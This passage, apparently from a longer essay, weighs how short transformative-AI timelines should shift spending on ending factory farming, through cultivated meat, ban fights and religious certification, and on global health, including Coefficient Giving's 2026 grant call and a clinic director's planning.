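The need to build factories is a weaker reason to expect a delay. At current productivity, producing just 0.3% of the world's meat in 2030 would take 11 to 44 times the bioreactor capacity of the whole pharmaceutical industry. But critics of *Do short AI timelines make other cause areas useless* pointed out that AI could also speed up construction. One sceptic of the AI solution conceded this and put more weight on social and legal resistance.

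Habit is the hardest obstacle to judge because so few people can buy cultivated meat. Among Americans who say they are unlikely to try it, 37% prefer ordinary meat and 36% think cultivated meat is unnatural. But surveys are a poor guide to what people buy. In one study that didn't include cultivated meat, people chose a meat-free meal 59% of the time in a hypothetical test, compared with 36% in real sales.

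Price may not determine which meat people eat either. *AI probably won't make factory farms obsolete* (2026) argues that robots and better genetics would make ordinary meat cheaper too. Someone with a millionaire's income who could eat either kind for about $10 a year would choose whichever they liked more. The article estimates an 80% chance that AI makes cultivated meat possible and, if it does, a 40% chance that cultivated meat becomes most of the meat people eat, or 32% overall. The blogger it responds to had used 80% and 70%, or 56% overall. The author calls the 40% a forecast based on feeling, and it assumes that humans as we know them still exist. Greater wealth could also improve conditions for farm animals, since paying for good conditions would take a much smaller share of people's income.

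Farmers will probably fight cultivated meat, as they have in the states that banned it. Large meat companies might not, because it would spare them bird flu and slaughterhouses and could eventually cost less. Lewis Bollard, who works on farmed animal welfare, is less hopeful. *AI does not absolve us of helping animals* cites an August 2025 interview in which he said that better technology could make farming even more intensive, and that cultural and political barriers would remain even if AI invented an excellent substitute.

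The evidence from bans and shoppers makes a quick end to factory farming unlikely in a world that still has parliaments and supermarkets like today's. It is very weak evidence about a world in which superintelligence has replaced them, the world many of the optimists have in mind. A critic of the seven-condition article argued that such a world is far more likely, since AI that can do nearly all work cheaply would leave almost everyone unemployed and upend politics. The article's author replied that institutions and tastes may change slowly, at least for a while.

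### What each answer means for campaigns

| If this happens | More valuable now | Less valuable now |
|---|---|---|
| Cultivated meat replaces farms soon after AI arrives | Reforms that reach animals within a year or two | Slow campaigns and long-term movement building |
| AI solves the science but law and habit keep farms open | Fighting bans, religious certification, a trained core of advocates | Laboratory work that AI will soon repeat |
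| AI changes little for decades | Ordinary corporate campaigns and research on meat substitutes | Money held back for a transition |
| Superintelligence replaces today's institutions | AI safety, and perhaps the values of AI systems | Nearly all other animal work |

Stunners are a reasonable choice in the first three cases because the animals benefit before anyone finds out what AI will do. Fighting bans is useful in the second and third.

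*TAI-driven clean meat won't solve the problem* (2026) plans mainly for the second case. It estimates a more than 20% chance that AI will show how to make competitive cultivated meat within about 15 years. A dollar spent on ending factory farming might then do two to five times as much good, so the article recommends saving money and training campaigners now. It expects most current spending on cultivated meat technology to make a negligible difference compared with what AI will do.

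The case for saving money is weaker than the multiple suggests. If the breakthrough has a 20% chance of happening and nothing changes otherwise, a dollar spent later does on average only 1.2 to 1.8 times as much good as a dollar spent now. Over 15 years, the lower figure is a gain of about 1% a year, before investment returns. Campaigners also take years to train, and the article itself concludes that expected new donations are a reason to build capacity rather than hold cash.

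Its advice on religious certification rests on similar reasoning. Up to two billion Muslims might refuse cultivated meat that isn't halal. In May 2025 an international body of Islamic scholars approved cultivated meat under certain conditions, but companies' production methods don't yet meet them. Negotiating with religious authorities could take years, and would be useful whether AI or human scientists perfected the meat.

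Moulange and McAuliffe agree about fighting bans but would still fund some technical work. AI can help only if it has data to learn from, and companies keep theirs secret. Public data about cells and their nutrients could therefore become more valuable as AI improves, even if AI outperforms the laboratories that collected it. A much more capable AI might run its own experiments, which would make the data less valuable. Moulange and McAuliffe looked only five years ahead and assumed no transformative AI in that time.

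### Are grantmakers ignoring short timelines?

Conrad, who funds alternatives to meat, argued in August 2026 that grantmakers outside AI were preparing for only one consequence of AI, a large increase in donations. They were planning very large projects and moving to San Francisco to meet donors, but had mostly not asked how AI would change the problems they work on. Conrad put the chance of transformative AI within five years at 25% to 60%.

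Conrad's main example is regulation. If AI will soon speed up the science of cultivated meat, a funder should move money from science to policy, because approval and bans will be the main obstacles. This can be the better choice even if AI probably won't arrive in time. Suppose a laboratory grant does 4 units of good if AI doesn't arrive in time and none if it does, while a grant for regulatory work does 1 unit without AI and 10 with it. The regulatory grant is better if the chance of AI arriving in time is above 23%, which is just below Conrad's range.

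If the future is too strange for either grant to matter, both are worth nothing, so that possibility doesn't affect this comparison, though it does affect the choice between regulatory work and AI safety. One reader found it odd to accept such early dates for transformative AI without asking whether to leave the field. Conrad agreed and has been considering leaving, but thinks few grantmakers will switch, partly because their experience is more valuable where they are. Conrad admits this may be a form of denial.

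Conrad also thinks funders are missing new projects that would do 10 to 100 times as much good as their usual grants if AI arrived soon, but doesn't name any. A year earlier, Vaintrob and West had looked for such projects in animal welfare and found almost none ready to fund. The regulatory example is more persuasive because people already know how to do the work.

### Preparing health care for what AI might invent

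In June 2026 Coefficient Giving said that the vast majority of its work on health, science and economic growth didn't focus on the possibility of transformative AI. Its *Global Health and Wellbeing in an Era of Transformative AI* offered $10 million to $30 million for projects that did focus on it, with applications open until 21 August. Even $30 million is only 3% of what Coefficient Giving committed to GiveWell's programmes for the year, most of which deliver help quickly.

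As with cultivated meat, some medical research projects could lose value while others keep or gain it. AI may soon read the literature, choose targets and design molecules far faster than people can, while laboratory work, clinical trials, approval and manufacturing speed up much less. AI is therefore likely to overtake researchers funded to search for malaria drugs by hand. But a grant to build trial sites in poor countries might become more valuable, because there would be more drugs to test and the sites take years to set up. Training regulators and collecting medical data on people missing from current records might also become more valuable.

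The funder wanted both research and practical preparation, and offered grants of three sizes:

- **Under $100,000:** short studies, such as a map of which stages of drug development AI will speed up, or a list of the jobs most exposed to AI in poorer countries.
- **$100,000 to $1 million:** longer programmes, such as research on how governments can raise money if they collect less tax from wages, or a policy expert working inside a health ministry or international body.
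- **$1 million to $10 million:** new organisations, for example one that prepares funders for a surge of new medicines, or a team that designs an institution to bring AI's benefits to the poor.

The call excluded work on extinction and projects that simply use AI as a tool in clinics, schools or farms, which Coefficient funds elsewhere. In *Global Health and Wellbeing in an Era of Transformative AI*, the version for an effective altruism forum, Mousa (2026) explains that Coefficient cared more about getting people to work on the problem than about research papers specified in advance. It was unlikely to fund research unless somebody would use the results to make a decision.

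Some of these projects look sensible even if AI achieves less than expected. Trial sites can test ordinary drugs, and a better tax system would still help governments. An institution for sharing AI's benefits is useful only if those benefits are large, so it makes sense to fund its design first and build it later.

The clinic director could sort her plans the same way. On almost any forecast, treatment this year helps patients before the transition, while a new building that opens in 2030 may not. Her trained nurses, patient records and good relations with the health ministry could be useful whenever the transition comes, since a company with a new malaria vaccine would need somewhere to test it.
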